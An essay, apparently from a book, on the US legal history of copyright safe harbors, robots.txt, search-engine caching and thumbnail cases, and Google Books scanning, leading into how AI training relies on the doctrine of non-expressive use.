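On Monday, March 2, 2026, she looks up the blog host's agent in the Copyright Office's directory and sends a signed notice. She identifies her photograph and gives the address of the page that shows it, along with her contact details. She states that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized, but she swears under penalty of perjury only that she has authority to act for the copyright owner. The host can disregard the notice if she leaves out the page's address. If she only forgets to sign it, the host must try to contact her or otherwise help her fix it before disregarding it.

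The host does not have to decide who is right. If it leaves the picture up, it risks losing its safe harbor. If it removes the picture in good faith and follows the remaining steps, it is not liable to the blogger for the removal. It takes the picture down on March 3 and promptly tells him.

On March 9 the host receives his counter-notice. In it he identifies the picture and where it appeared, and gives his name, address and telephone number. He swears under penalty of perjury that he believes the host removed the picture because of a mistake or misidentification, and he consents to the jurisdiction of a federal court, where the photographer could sue him. The host sends her a copy and must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, between March 23 and March 27, unless she reports that she has sued to stop him.

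The blogger's picture stays offline for at least 20 days even if the woman who claimed infringement never responds. She owes damages if she knowingly misrepresented that it infringed, but not if she made an honest mistake. To get his post back, the blogger has to swear to more than she did and expose himself to a lawsuit.

The notice procedure lets a copyright owner get a plainly infringing picture removed without a lawyer or a court. But she has to opt out one copy at a time, so if someone else posts the same picture the next day, she must send another notice.

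### How the bargain worked

Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in 2007 over clips that users had uploaded. YouTube removed clips when Viacom complained, but Viacom argued that the company knew infringement was widespread and had welcomed it. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York held that a host loses protection if it knows of specific infringing items, but not if it is only generally aware that its users infringe. The court sent the case back, and YouTube won again in 2013. Samuelson writes that the safe harbor protected YouTube because the company followed the notice procedure, even though its officials had been contemptuous of copyright. After the case, copyright owners had to find and report each clip, however common infringement was on the site.

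Large copyright owners automated their takedown notices. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) report in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that by late 2015 Google's web search was receiving about 17 million removal requests a week. They interviewed and surveyed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had people read them. Others received so many that they had automated removal as well, and some did more than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted owners remove material directly.

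Urban and colleagues then drew a random sample from 108 million takedown requests that Lumen, a public archive, had collected over six months. Most had gone to Google's web search. Law students and the lead researchers checked the sampled requests by hand. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. One in 14 raised a possible fair use defense.

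A separate sample of requests to Google's image search looked worse, with 70 percent raising serious questions. But one person sent 53 percent of them, all probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to about 36 percent. According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, the main problems in the two samples differed, with automated senders mostly failing to identify works properly and small owners who wrote their own notices mostly making weak claims. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were even worse on average, but that automation had produced more notices than people could meaningfully review.

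A University of Akron blog post called the study narrow and misleading, and said its findings did not support its proposals for reform. Google helped fund the work, though Urban and colleagues say it had no part in the methods or results. The 30 percent figure includes requests aimed at websites that had already shut down, and a request that identifies the copyrighted work badly may still target an infringing copy. The study therefore does not show how much lawful material disappeared. The samples contained no counter-notices, but that is weak evidence that users rarely send them, because Section 512 provides the counter-notice procedure for hosted material and most of these requests concerned search links. The interviews are better evidence, since online services there called counter-notices impractical and said users rarely sent them.

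Copyright owners, by contrast, told Urban and colleagues that notices could not keep up with large-scale infringement, especially on foreign sites that ignored them. In May 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its report *Section 512 of Title 17* that the balance Congress had intended in 1998 had tilted against copyright owners. It criticized both the courts and the technology industry, in part over the repeat-infringer condition. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that courts have read that condition too loosely to give owners what Congress promised them. It also saw promise in a bill that would have the Librarian of Congress develop standard technical measures. As of late 2025 the copyright industries had not persuaded Congress to change the safe harbors.

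### The case for the shields

Defenders argue that services built on users' posts could not exist without these protections. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) lists email, Yelp, Etsy and Reddit among the services that Congress protected so that people could speak online without needing money or technical skill. Copyright liability poses the same problem with larger sums, because statutory damages are awarded for each work infringed. Everyone Urban and colleagues questioned, including copyright owners, called the Section 512 safe harbors fundamental, and one online service described the section as the "foundational legal enabler of online services".

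Companies have an interest in praising a law that protects them, and nobody can observe an American internet without Section 230. Still, the argument for protection is strong for small hosts, which could not survive one large judgment or pay for a filter like YouTube's. It is a better argument for some protection than for the broad protection *Zeran* read into Section 230. Reddit and Etsy host text and pictures under Section 512, where ignoring a copyright complaint can make them liable, and they have survived. Wilkinson was right that hosts would remove material without judging the complaint, but copyright liability after notice did not make hosting impossible. Libel might be harder, because a host can often compare a copy with the original but cannot easily find out whether a stranger accused of fraud committed it.

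### Material made by someone else

Both shields depend on the material having come from someone other than the company. Section 230 covers information "provided by another". Section 512 covers a host's storage "at the direction of a user", and covers a network only if someone else started the transmission and the network passed the material along unchanged. Whyte relied on the same fact when he held that Erlich, not Netcom, had caused the copies.

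The usual reasons for protecting a platform are that it did not choose its users' words, that it often could not have read them first, and that the injured person can sue the author. The last reason can fail. Zeran never sued the person who posted his phone number, and he said that AOL's poor records had made that person impossible to identify. All three reasons are weaker when a company's own system composes the words, and lawyers now dispute whether either safe harbor covers what a chatbot writes.

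## Search engines: copying unless told not to, 1994–2007

The safe harbors deal mostly with material that users send to a service, but a search engine collects its own. Its crawler, a program also called a robot or spider, fetches a web page, follows the links on it to other pages, and stores a copy of each so that people can search them. Congress never said plainly whether a search engine may copy everyone's pages to build its index. The working answer came from a convention among programmers, which judges later relied on.

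### A notice for robots

Some early web robots swamped sites with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, according to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). Others wandered into endless trees of generated pages or set off scripts that took actions such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster came up with a remedy after robots overwhelmed his website, as Google's Gary Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Koster first proposed it in 1993. When he posted the agreed version on July 3, 1994, he wrote in *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994) that most robots in operation already followed it or would soon.

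The remedy is a text file called robots.txt, which a site owner places at a fixed address where any robot can find it. A short one looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /tmp/

User-agent: cybermapper
Disallow: /
```

The first line applies to every robot that the file does not name, and the second is a request that those robots not visit any address beginning with /tmp/. The last two lines are a request that a robot called cybermapper stay off the whole site. Without the final slash, they would allow cybermapper to visit every page.

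If a site has no robots.txt file, "all robots will consider themselves welcome". That default suited Koster's problem, because most sites had no trouble with robots and the few that did could write a file. But the people who agreed on it mostly wrote robots themselves, and they were thinking about overloaded computers. The 1994 document does not mention copyright, and it gives sites no way to tell a robot's owner what to do with pages after fetching them. As the document acknowledges, only a server's administrator can edit the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on someone else's site has no say.

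Compliance with the protocol is voluntary. According to the document, it is unofficial and "not enforced by anybody", and the internet's standards body did not publish it as a proposed standard until 2022. Yet by 2000 the main search engines, including Yahoo, Google and AltaVista, followed it. From 1996 site owners could also put tags in individual pages, for instance to keep a page out of search results.

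### eBay and the robot that would not leave

The first important dispute was between eBay and Bidder's Edge, whose robot ignored eBay's instructions to stay out. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 percent of the items in its database came from eBay. The two companies discussed a license in 1999 but disagreed about how Bidder's Edge would get the listings. eBay wanted it to query the site only when a customer ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in bulk so that its own searches would be faster.

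Bidder's Edge stopped copying eBay's auction listings when eBay asked, then resumed after learning that competitors were still listing them. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around this by sending its requests through other people's computers. The co-founder of Bidder's Edge had written in 1997 that "well-behaved robots" should still check robots.txt.

eBay dropped its copyright claim and relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte, who had decided *Netcom* five years earlier, ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using robots to copy the auction database without eBay's written authorization. He held that eBay's servers were private property, which eBay opened to the public on conditions, and that eBay had told robots they were not allowed.

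eBay had little evidence of harm. Bidder's Edge sent it about 100,000 requests a day, but by eBay's own figures these were at most 1.53 percent of the requests it received. eBay compared them to an army of robots entering a shop to check prices. Whyte replied that the robots would be invisible and make up fewer than two in every hundred customers. He still ruled for eBay, because other companies would copy the practice if he allowed it, and together they might slow or crash the site. The Supreme Court had required a likelihood of future harm in *Sony*, but Whyte was deciding only whether to stop the robots until trial, and a possibility of serious harm can be enough for that.

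Whyte's reasoning could have threatened ordinary search engines. He wrote that even a robot with permission to make single queries exceeded it by making repeated ones, and every search engine makes repeated queries. If other courts had agreed, a crawler might have needed permission first, even if copyright law allowed the copying. But two months earlier a federal judge in Los Angeles had dismissed a similar trespass claim by Ticketmaster, holding that copyright law displaced it. The owner in Whyte's case had also objected in every available way, so he did not have to decide how to treat an owner who had not objected.

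Each side had told Whyte that the internet would cease to function if it lost. He suspected that it would keep growing either way.

### Thumbnails as pointers

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used his pictures to draw people to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. In January 1999 the crawler of Arriba Soft, a search engine that showed its results as small pictures, copied thirty-five of his photographs. It downloaded each one at full size, made a low-resolution thumbnail and deleted the large copy. After Kelly objected, Arriba removed the thumbnails from his own sites and stopped crawling them. When he sued and identified more of his pictures on other people's sites, Arriba did the same for those sites.

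Arriba conceded that the thumbnails infringed unless they were fair use. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that they were. Kelly argued that Arriba had not transformed his pictures because it had added nothing to them. The court answered that a copy can be transformative if it serves a different function. The thumbnails did, because they helped people find things on the internet, whereas Kelly's photographs were made to be looked at. Turning a music CD into computer files doesn't qualify, since people listen to both for entertainment.

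On the other factors, the creativity of the photographs favored Kelly, but only slightly because he had already published them online. The amount copied favored neither side, because a searcher has to see the whole picture to recognize it. The market factor favored Arriba because a thumbnail turns blurry when enlarged, so nobody could sell it as a substitute, and because the search results guided people to Kelly's website "rather than away from it".

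For about six months in 1999, clicking a thumbnail opened the full-size photograph inside one of Arriba's own pages, next to Arriba's advertising, so a user who only wanted to see the picture had no need to visit Kelly's site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fair Use" on the Internet*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2002 that this display infringed. The court withdrew that opinion the next year because neither side had properly raised the issue. *Kelly* therefore approved the thumbnails, which sent people to the photographer's site, but did not decide whether Arriba could display the full-size photographs in a way that could keep users from visiting it.

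### Silence as permission

Since 1998 Google had offered a "Cached" link beside many search results. The link opened Google's stored copy of the page, which was useful if the original site was down or had changed. Unlike a thumbnail, the copy let a reader see the whole text without visiting the site. A site owner could prevent this by adding a "no-archive" tag to the page, which took a few seconds.

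Over three days in January 2004, Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, wrote 51 short works. He registered a separate copyright for each and posted them free on a new website. His robots.txt file allowed all robots to visit the site, and he deliberately left out the no-archive tag, which he knew would have stopped Google from showing stored copies of his pages. He then sued Google for $2.55 million, or $50,000 a work. The judge found that he had set out to "manufacture a claim".

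In *Field v. Google Inc.* (2006), Judge Robert Jones of the federal district court in Nevada ruled for Google on every ground it raised. Following *Netcom*, he held that the person who clicked the link to a cached page made the copy and that Google's computers only responded. He added that Google would win even if it had done the copying, because its use was fair and a Section 512 safe harbor covered its cache, which kept pages for about 14 to 20 days.

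Jones's most influential ground was implied license, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. Silence can be enough if the owner knows about the use and encourages it. Field admitted he knew Google would show cached links unless he used the tag, and Jones concluded that Google could reasonably take the missing tag as consent. For similar reasons, he also held that Field could not stay silent, let Google rely on his silence and then sue.

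The result is hard to fault on those facts, but they were unusual. Few site owners know what Field knew, and someone who has never heard of a tag does not consent by leaving it out. Jones also cited the billions of pages whose owners allowed cached links as evidence that they did not see the cache as a substitute for their sites. That evidence is weak because most people keep a default whether or not they like it. His examples of Disney and ESPN were stronger evidence because those companies had the staff to make a deliberate choice.

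Field objected only to the copies users received when they clicked a cached link, not to the crawler's copying. The case therefore did not decide whether a search engine needs permission to copy a page for its index.

These limits soon dropped out of accounts of the case. That January, a trade report in Search Engine Watch, *Google & Search Engine Cached Pages Legal, If They Offer Opt-Out*, told publishers that anyone who did not block caching had given search engines an implied license, though its writer disagreed with the ruling. ARL (2007), a paper from the Association of Research Libraries, identified several legal theories in *Field* and *Parker*, a similar Pennsylvania case, that libraries could use to preserve websites. When a court followed *Field* in 2008, the law firm Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008) described Field as an author who had failed to deploy a robots.txt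 file. In fact he had written one to invite the robots in. The mistake made his case look like that of the millions of site owners who simply have no such file.

### Public benefit against a small market

Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models to subscribers, who needed a password to see them. Google did not index the pages behind the password. But other websites had republished the pictures without permission, and Google's image search copied thumbnails from those sites. Perfect 10 sent Google notices of infringement from 2001 to 2005 and sued in 2004.

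Perfect 10 could use robots.txt to tell search engines not to copy its own site. It could not do this for the sites that had copied its pictures without permission, because only their operators could write those sites' robots.txt files. Perfect 10 therefore lacked the choice that the opt-out had supposedly given Field.

Perfect 10 also had a better argument about harm than Kelly. It had licensed another company to sell small versions of its pictures for cell phones, and Google's thumbnails were small versions too. The trial judge thought people who could get the pictures free from Google would be less likely to buy them, and he ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails. He also noted that some sites with stolen pictures carried Google's advertising, so Google could earn money by sending people there.

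The Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the order in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007). It reasoned that a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and that this might be more transformative than a parody, since a parody usually entertains people as the original does. The court faulted the trial judge for recognizing the great public value of search without weighing it against the harm. Nobody had shown that any user had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the court concluded that the harm to that market "remains hypothetical". The figures for Google's advertising revenue did not separate out the infringing sites, so the commercial benefit from those sites was also unproven.

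The court gave Google the benefit of the doubt by treating the missing evidence about downloads as favoring neither side, even though it said Google had the burden of proving fair use. Perfect 10 had a paying licensee, so its phone market was real, and only the size of the loss was unknown. The result still seems right, because a ban would have made image search less useful to protect a business with no proven loss. But the ruling depended on that balance, and a court could decide differently if the copied material clearly displaced sales or the public gained less from the copying.

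The court also ruled on full-size images, which *Kelly* had left undecided. Google did not store these images, but its pages gave a user's browser their addresses on other sites. The court held that a company without a copy of an image cannot directly infringe by displaying it, so who had displayed an image depended on where the file was stored, not on what the user saw.

### Copies for visitors

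The rulings made sense because search engines and websites had an exchange, almost always without a contract. A site let the crawler copy its pages, and the search engine sent it visitors, who might buy something or look at an advertisement. The thumbnails of Kelly's photographs were lawful partly because they led people to his site. Google's cached pages linked to the originals, and Jones found no evidence that anyone had used the cached copies instead of visiting Field's site. A search engine that answered the question itself, leaving people no reason to click, would have been a much harder case.

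Not all publishers thought they had chosen this exchange. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Google and the Copyright Wars*, Sanford and Brown (2009) accepted that publishers liked the traffic but argued that, with only a few search engines, they had "little choice but to play by their rules". They also pointed out that showing only a few lines of a page does not settle the copyright question, because the engine has stored the whole page. An owner could refuse to be copied, but its pages would then be missing from the search results readers used.

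Critics' more basic objection was that copyright is normally opt-in. SCL's *When is a search engine not a search engine?* (2006) described Google as trying to change that principle to opt-out. In the related dispute over Google's book scanning, Pat Schroeder, who led the American publishers' association, said opt-out was "turning every principle of copyright law on its ear", according to LLRX's *The Google Library Project* (2006).

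Some courts agreed with the critics. In September 2006 a Belgian court ordered Google to remove the country's French- and German-language newspapers from Google News and its cache because Google did not have the publishers' consent. When the court upheld the ruling, the legal news service Out-Law reported that the decision would require every search engine to get permission before copying a site's pages or even snippets of text. In the United States, Bashor (2006) wrote in *The Cache Cow* that search engines were possibly infringing copyright and proposed a system to compensate site owners.

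Google replied on its blog that comprehensive search would be impossible if it needed permission to index a page. Google (2006) added that it always let owners opt out "quickly and easily". That November it told an Australian Senate committee that the internet would "promptly grind to a halt" if search engines needed advance permission, according to Fierce Wireless' *Google issues warning on Australia's proposed Internet rules*. Jones had already found in *Field* that a search engine could not personally contact every site owner.

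The reply is convincing about personal contact, but it does not rule out every form of opt-in. Site owners could already use robots.txt to allow crawling as well as forbid it, and Field's own file allowed it. Koster's group could have decided that a missing file meant "keep out". Crawlers would then have indexed only sites with a file that let them in, without any letters or negotiations, and an owner who wanted visitors would have had to write two lines of text. But the index would have left out the pages of everyone who never learned about the file, including many who would have welcomed visitors. Since most owners probably wanted visitors, opt-out was a sensible default for an index that sent people back to the source.

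Opt-out was harder to justify for other uses of the same copies. In 2006, Search Engine Watch's *Google Talks On Its Approach To Content & Copyright* supported opt-out for indexing but expressed hope that Google would make cached pages opt-in. The 1994 convention could not make this distinction, because a site without the file was open to robots whatever their owners planned to do with the pages. Changing the default would also have been far more disruptive by 2006 than in 1994, because search engines had been copying pages this way for about ten years and a switch to opt-in would have removed every page whose owner did not respond.

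## Book scanning: the rejected agreement and the fair use ruling, 2004–2016

Website owners could write a robots.txt file, but printed books have no equivalent, and many books in research libraries were long out of print. In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several major research libraries, and it did not ask the copyright owners first. Anyone could search the full text of the scanned books for free and see a few lines, called snippets, around the search term. The libraries lent the books and received digital copies in return.

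Google eventually scanned more than 20 million books. At least four million of them were still in copyright and were copied without permission, according to the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Guild, a writers' association, sued with several authors in September 2005, and publishers sued the same year. Google argued that its scanning was fair use, but no court ruled on that defense for eight years, partly because the parties tried to settle the question by contract.

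### The 2008 agreement and its revision

The authors had filed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If they settle and a judge finds the terms fair, the agreement binds every class member who has not opted out. A small group could therefore negotiate for the owners of millions of books, including owners nobody could find.

Google, the Guild, five authors, five publishers and the publishers' trade association signed the *Settlement Agreement* (2008) that October. After hundreds of objections, they replaced it in November 2009 with the *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2009), which covered fewer foreign books. Under both, Google could keep scanning, sell subscriptions to a database of books, sell online access to single books, and place advertisements on the books' pages.

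Google would pay at least $45 million for books it had already scanned, including at least $60 for each book whose owner filed a valid claim. The minimum for statutory damages was $750, but an author would have had to win in court to collect them. Google would deduct 10 percent of later revenue from sales and advertising for its costs and pay the owners 70 percent of the rest. On $100 of sales, the owners would get $63 and Google would keep $37. Google would also pay $34.5 million to notify the class and start a Book Rights Registry, which would look for owners and pay them. Authors and publishers would run the registry in equal numbers.

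The agreement would have let Google show and sell an out-of-print book by default until the owner objected, but Google would have needed the owner's permission to show any of an in-print book. LLRX's *A Guide for the Perplexed* (2008) estimated that 70 percent of published books were in copyright but no longer on sale. Readers could have previewed up to 20 percent of such a book, whereas Google had been showing three snippets per search.

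Some of these books were orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. The registry would hold the money these works earned. After five years it could spend some of it on looking for the owners, and after ten it could give what remained to literary charities. An independent fiduciary would decide on prices and other matters for owners who had not come forward.

### Terms for machine reading

The agreement also set terms for "non-display uses", which do not show the public any expression from a book. The definition's examples included indexing the full text, listing the key terms of each chapter, and Google's internal research and development. Google could make such uses of every book it scanned, including the in-print books it could not show to anyone.

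Owners would have earned nothing extra from the non-display uses. The revenue split covered only subscriptions, sales, advertising and a service for libraries, unless Google and the registry agreed to add something else. An owner could have stopped Google from displaying a book at any time. To stop the non-display uses, an owner would have had to ask Google to remove the scan, and for books already scanned the deadline was March 9, 2012.

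Suppose a woman wrote a history of her town in 1985, the book went out of print, and Google scanned it in 2008. Under the rejected agreement, if she never heard of it, Google could have sold the book, shown a fifth of it to anyone, and analyzed all of it. If she came forward in 2015, she could have stopped the sales and previews, but Google could have kept using the scan in its own research.

For outside researchers, the agreement provided a "research corpus", a full set of the library scans that up to two institutions in the United States would host. (Google could become a third host.) Researchers could run programs over the books but could not read them for their content. Permitted projects included studying how language changes, translating text automatically and improving search. The main conditions were these:

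- A researcher generally needed a tie to an American university, nonprofit or government agency. A company needed the consent of both Google and the registry.
- Each researcher had to file a description of the project for the host to review, and an institution had to accept responsibility for the researcher's conduct.
- Nobody could make direct commercial use of information extracted from the books without permission from Google and the registry, or use data from them in a service that competed with Google or the books' owners.
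- Researchers could sell algorithms that they had developed while working on the corpus.

Neither of the last two conditions clearly fits a trained language model. Its weights come from the text, as extracted data does, but they also work as part of a program.

Some readers saw early how valuable these rights could be. Days after the parties signed the first version of the agreement, Fred von Lohmann wrote on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's blog that mining all the world's books might help Google build automated translation and voice recognition, and that "those are just the things we can think of today". Borghi and Karapapa (2011), in *Non-display uses of copyright works*, treated such machine processing as a new kind of use whose legality no court had yet tested.

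### The objections

The plaintiffs' lawyers sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. About 500 submissions came back, most of them opposing the agreement, and some 6,800 class members opted out. Judge Denny Chin (2011) described the objections at length in his ruling on the agreement, *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*.

Many authors objected to the default itself. A British writer told the court, "I do not want my books to be digitized." Margaret Jane Ross, an author from Texas, wrote about her grandfather, who had published his own memoir in 1988 and had since died. She said Google would probably fail to find the publisher and treat the book as an orphan, but the family knew that his three daughters had inherited the copyright.

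The Justice Department, Amazon and Microsoft worried that the agreement would harm competition. Google's rights were not exclusive, so owners could also license their books to other companies. But the owners of orphan books could not be found to grant a license, so only Google would have permission to sell those books. A rival that scanned them would risk statutory damages. The Justice Department argued that a seller without the millions of orphan books could not compete with one that had them.

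France and Germany objected on behalf of their authors, as did writers' and publishers' groups in many other countries. Photographers and illustrators complained instead that the agreement left them out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court refused to let them join the case in November 2009, and the American Society of Media Photographers filed its own class action the next April. Supporters included the National Federation of the Blind, which told Chin that the agreement would give an estimated thirty million Americans who cannot read print unprecedented access to books.

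### Why Chin rejected the agreement

Chin turned the agreement down on March 22, 2011. He accepted that the parties had negotiated in good faith and that the payments were reasonable. Even the Justice Department thought the parties could properly settle the claims over past scanning for snippets. But Chin objected to the business arrangement for the future.

The authors had sued Google over scanning books, making them searchable and showing snippets. Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the company would not have tried to defend scanning and selling whole books. The agreement would therefore have released claims the lawsuit had never raised.

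Chin was also troubled by the agreement's effect on class members who stayed silent. In an ordinary class action, they give up a claim to damages for past conduct, but here they would have licensed the future use of their property. Google's lawyer replied that owners could pull their books from the program "at any point in time in the future". This was true of display and sale, but after the 2012 deadline owners could not withdraw their books from non-display uses. Chin added that the parties had little incentive to find missing owners, because Google could sell more if more works went unclaimed.

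Judge Chin concluded that Congress should decide who looks after orphan books, and on what terms. He quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Sony* that Congress has made new rules when new technology required them. But Congress had considered bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008 and enacted neither.

LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* suggests that the number of class members who objected mattered more to Chin than the merits of their objections. This seems to understate his point about silence, which would have been just as strong with ten objectors.

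Chin urged the parties to try again with an opt-in agreement. This would have met most objections, but it could not have covered orphan books, because their owners could not be found to opt in. Only a class action could have made those books available without a new statute, which may be why the parties never brought him an opt-in version he could approve.

Chin said little about machine reading. He mentioned Google's right to make non-display uses of in-print books, and he noted that the limits on commercial use of the research corpus could help Google keep rivals out of the search market. He did not discuss whether authors should be able to stop a company from analyzing their books by computer.

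### Search without text: HathiTrust

The next court to consider the scans heard a case about libraries. Judge Barrington Parker wrote in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014) that thirteen universities announced a shared repository for their digital copies in October 2008 and founded an organization called HathiTrust to run it. Patrons could search for a term and see which books contained it, but the results displayed none of the text. The Guild and a group of authors sued.

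The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the libraries' search tool was fair use. Judge Parker called it "a quintessentially transformative use" because a list of search results serves a different purpose from the page it came from. The court gave little weight to the creativity of the books and found it reasonable to copy them whole, since the search had to cover the full text. On market harm, it reasoned that a word search does not substitute for reading a book, and that the plaintiffs had not rebutted the libraries' evidence of their security measures.

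The court also allowed HathiTrust to give people with print disabilities access to the books. Samuelson points out that the court held this to be fair use even though it was not transformative. The ruling gave blind readers some of what they had hoped to get from the agreement.

### *Authors Guild v. Google*, factor by factor

In 2011 Chin accused Google of "wholesale, blatant copying", but in November 2013 he held that the copying was fair use. The Second Circuit affirmed his ruling on October 16, 2015. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". The case was harder than HathiTrust because Google made a profit and showed some of the text.

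**Purpose and character.** Leval found the search function highly transformative because it gave people information about books that they could not otherwise get. He relied on *HathiTrust* and on the earlier thumbnail cases, *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*. Snippets added to this purpose by showing how a book used the search term. A reader who wants books on Einstein's theories can skip one with 39 mentions of "Einstein" if the snippets show that "Einstein" is the name of the author's cat.

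Google ran no advertisements on the book search and took no payment when a searcher followed a link to buy a book. Peters, who had by then stepped down as head of the Copyright Office, stresses in *The Amended Google Book Settlement* that Google earns substantial advertising revenue from its search engine. Leval accepted that the project might strengthen that business but did not think an overall profit motive outweighed the purpose of the copying. He called the statement in *Sony* that commercial uses are presumptively unfair "enormously overstated".

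**Nature of the work.** The three plaintiffs' books were factual, but Leval gave this no weight and said his view would have been the same if they had been novels.

**Amount.** Google had copied every word, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), it kept copies on its servers and on backup tapes. Leval replied that a search tool needs the complete text to report reliably whether a word appears. He thought the important question was how much of the text the public could see, and Google had limited that in several ways:

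- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, and only one from any page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, which put about 22 percent of the text out of reach.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted.
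- It removed a book from snippet view if the owner asked.

The plaintiffs' lawyers hired researchers who spent weeks trying to extract the plaintiffs' books with different search terms. They never reached 16 percent of a book, and what they got was mostly scattered fragments. Leval added that even all the words of a book would be a poor substitute for it if they came in alphabetical order.

**Effect on the market.** Leval conceded that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needs to know what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find it in a snippet from a biography and never buy or borrow the book. But copyright does not protect facts like that one. The loss had to be "meaningful or significant" to count heavily against fair use, and few people would spend weeks collecting fragments of a book they could buy cheaply.

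The authors also argued that Google had taken a licensing market from them, citing the rejected agreement as evidence that such a market could exist. Leval correctly answered that the agreement would have let the public read large parts of books, which search and snippets did not. The non-display clause was the part of the agreement closest to what Google was doing, and it set no separate price. Non-display uses may still have had value, because Google would have received them as part of a package it was paying for.

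### What the ruling depended on

Leval also considered the risk of leaks. Google stored the scans on computers walled off from the public internet, with the same security it used for its confidential information, and the plaintiffs' own expert praised its systems. Each library could download copies only of books it had supplied, under a contract that required it to obey copyright law. The University of Michigan's contract mentioned robots.txt as one way to keep automated visitors away from its copies.

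He repeatedly limited his conclusions to the service "as presently structured" or to the evidence before him. For most of the facts he relied on, he also explained what might have changed the result:

| What Google did | What could have changed the result |
|---|---|
| It copied books to provide information about them. | Copying for a purpose with no bearing on the original would need its own justification. |
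| It showed small, scattered fragments. | A searcher who could get 16 percent of a book in one coherent block would raise "a very different question". |
| It offered no effective substitute for the books. | Copying that put a significant substitute on the market could fail even with a transformative purpose. |
| It kept the full digital text from the public. | If it had converted the books and opened the digital versions to the public, the authors' claim "would be strong". |
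| It protected the scans well. | Exposing authors to an unreasonable risk of theft could defeat the defense. |
| It gave copies to libraries that had promised to use them lawfully. | Google could be liable if it knew of or encouraged infringement by the libraries. |

The Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that a copy is transformative only if it adds new expression, and that the appeals courts disagreed about this. Google's *Brief in Opposition* (2016) denied that the courts disagreed. In April 2016 the Court declined the case without giving reasons. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so Leval's opinion bound only the courts of the Second Circuit, though judges elsewhere could follow it.

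### What a yes-or-no answer left out

A finding of fair use means the copier pays nothing, while a finding of infringement can mean enormous damages. The agreement had offered something in between. After 2016, authors received no payment for the scanning. Readers who wanted the whole of an out-of-print book still in copyright usually had to find a printed copy in a library or secondhand, even if Google had already scanned the book. There was also no registry to help anyone who later wanted to license books in bulk.

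An important advantage of the ruling over the agreement was that any company or library could rely on it. The agreement would have given Google alone a license to orphan books and a veto over companies that wanted to use the research corpus. The ruling also kept whole books under the control of their owners, including owners who had never heard of the lawsuit. I think Chin was right to reject the agreement on these grounds, even though the public lost a great deal of access.

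The larger failure was that nobody replaced the rejected agreement. Chin had left orphan works to Congress, which did not act. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective license with similar goals, but Samuelson reports that an overwhelming majority of the responses were negative. She also notes that everyone was using Google's book search by the time the courts ruled on fair use. A ruling against Google would then have taken away a tool people relied on, whereas in 2005 it would have stopped a project that had barely started.

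The agreement was in some respects a poor model for machine reading, since it offered authors no separate payment and a right of refusal that expired. But it at least set different rules for search, academic research and commercial products. The Guild complained in its petition that Google was also using the scans for internal research and development. Leval's conclusion covers the scanning, the search function, the snippets and the libraries' copies, but does not mention that use. Developers who wanted to analyze books for other purposes therefore had no license to buy and no ruling directly on point. They argued by analogy from the search cases and drew on a theory of "non-expressive use" that scholars were developing. AI companies now rely on both rulings, although Charlesworth argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that the rulings depended on the copiers not exploiting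 the authors' expression.

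## How machine learning adopted these rules, 2009–2022

The rulings on search engines and book scanning protected tools that help people find works. AI developers instead copy works to train models. Legal scholars connected the two through the theory of non-expressive use, under which copying is generally lawful when a machine extracts information from a work and no reader receives the author's expression. The theory builds on older cases, including a dispute over video games.

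### Copies that customers never see

Accolade, a game developer, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. It considered a license but decided against it because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games. Instead, its engineers bought a console and three Sega cartridges, converted the programs on them into code that people can read, and printed it out. By comparing the three programs, they worked out how a game has to communicate with the console. They put these requirements in a manual, which Accolade used to make its own games compatible. According to its employees, the finished games shared only 20 to 25 bytes with Sega's, out of at least 500,000.

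In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies, those made during development, do not infringe if the finished product is not similar to the original. But it found that Accolade's copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the parts of the programs that copyright does not protect and had no other way to reach them.

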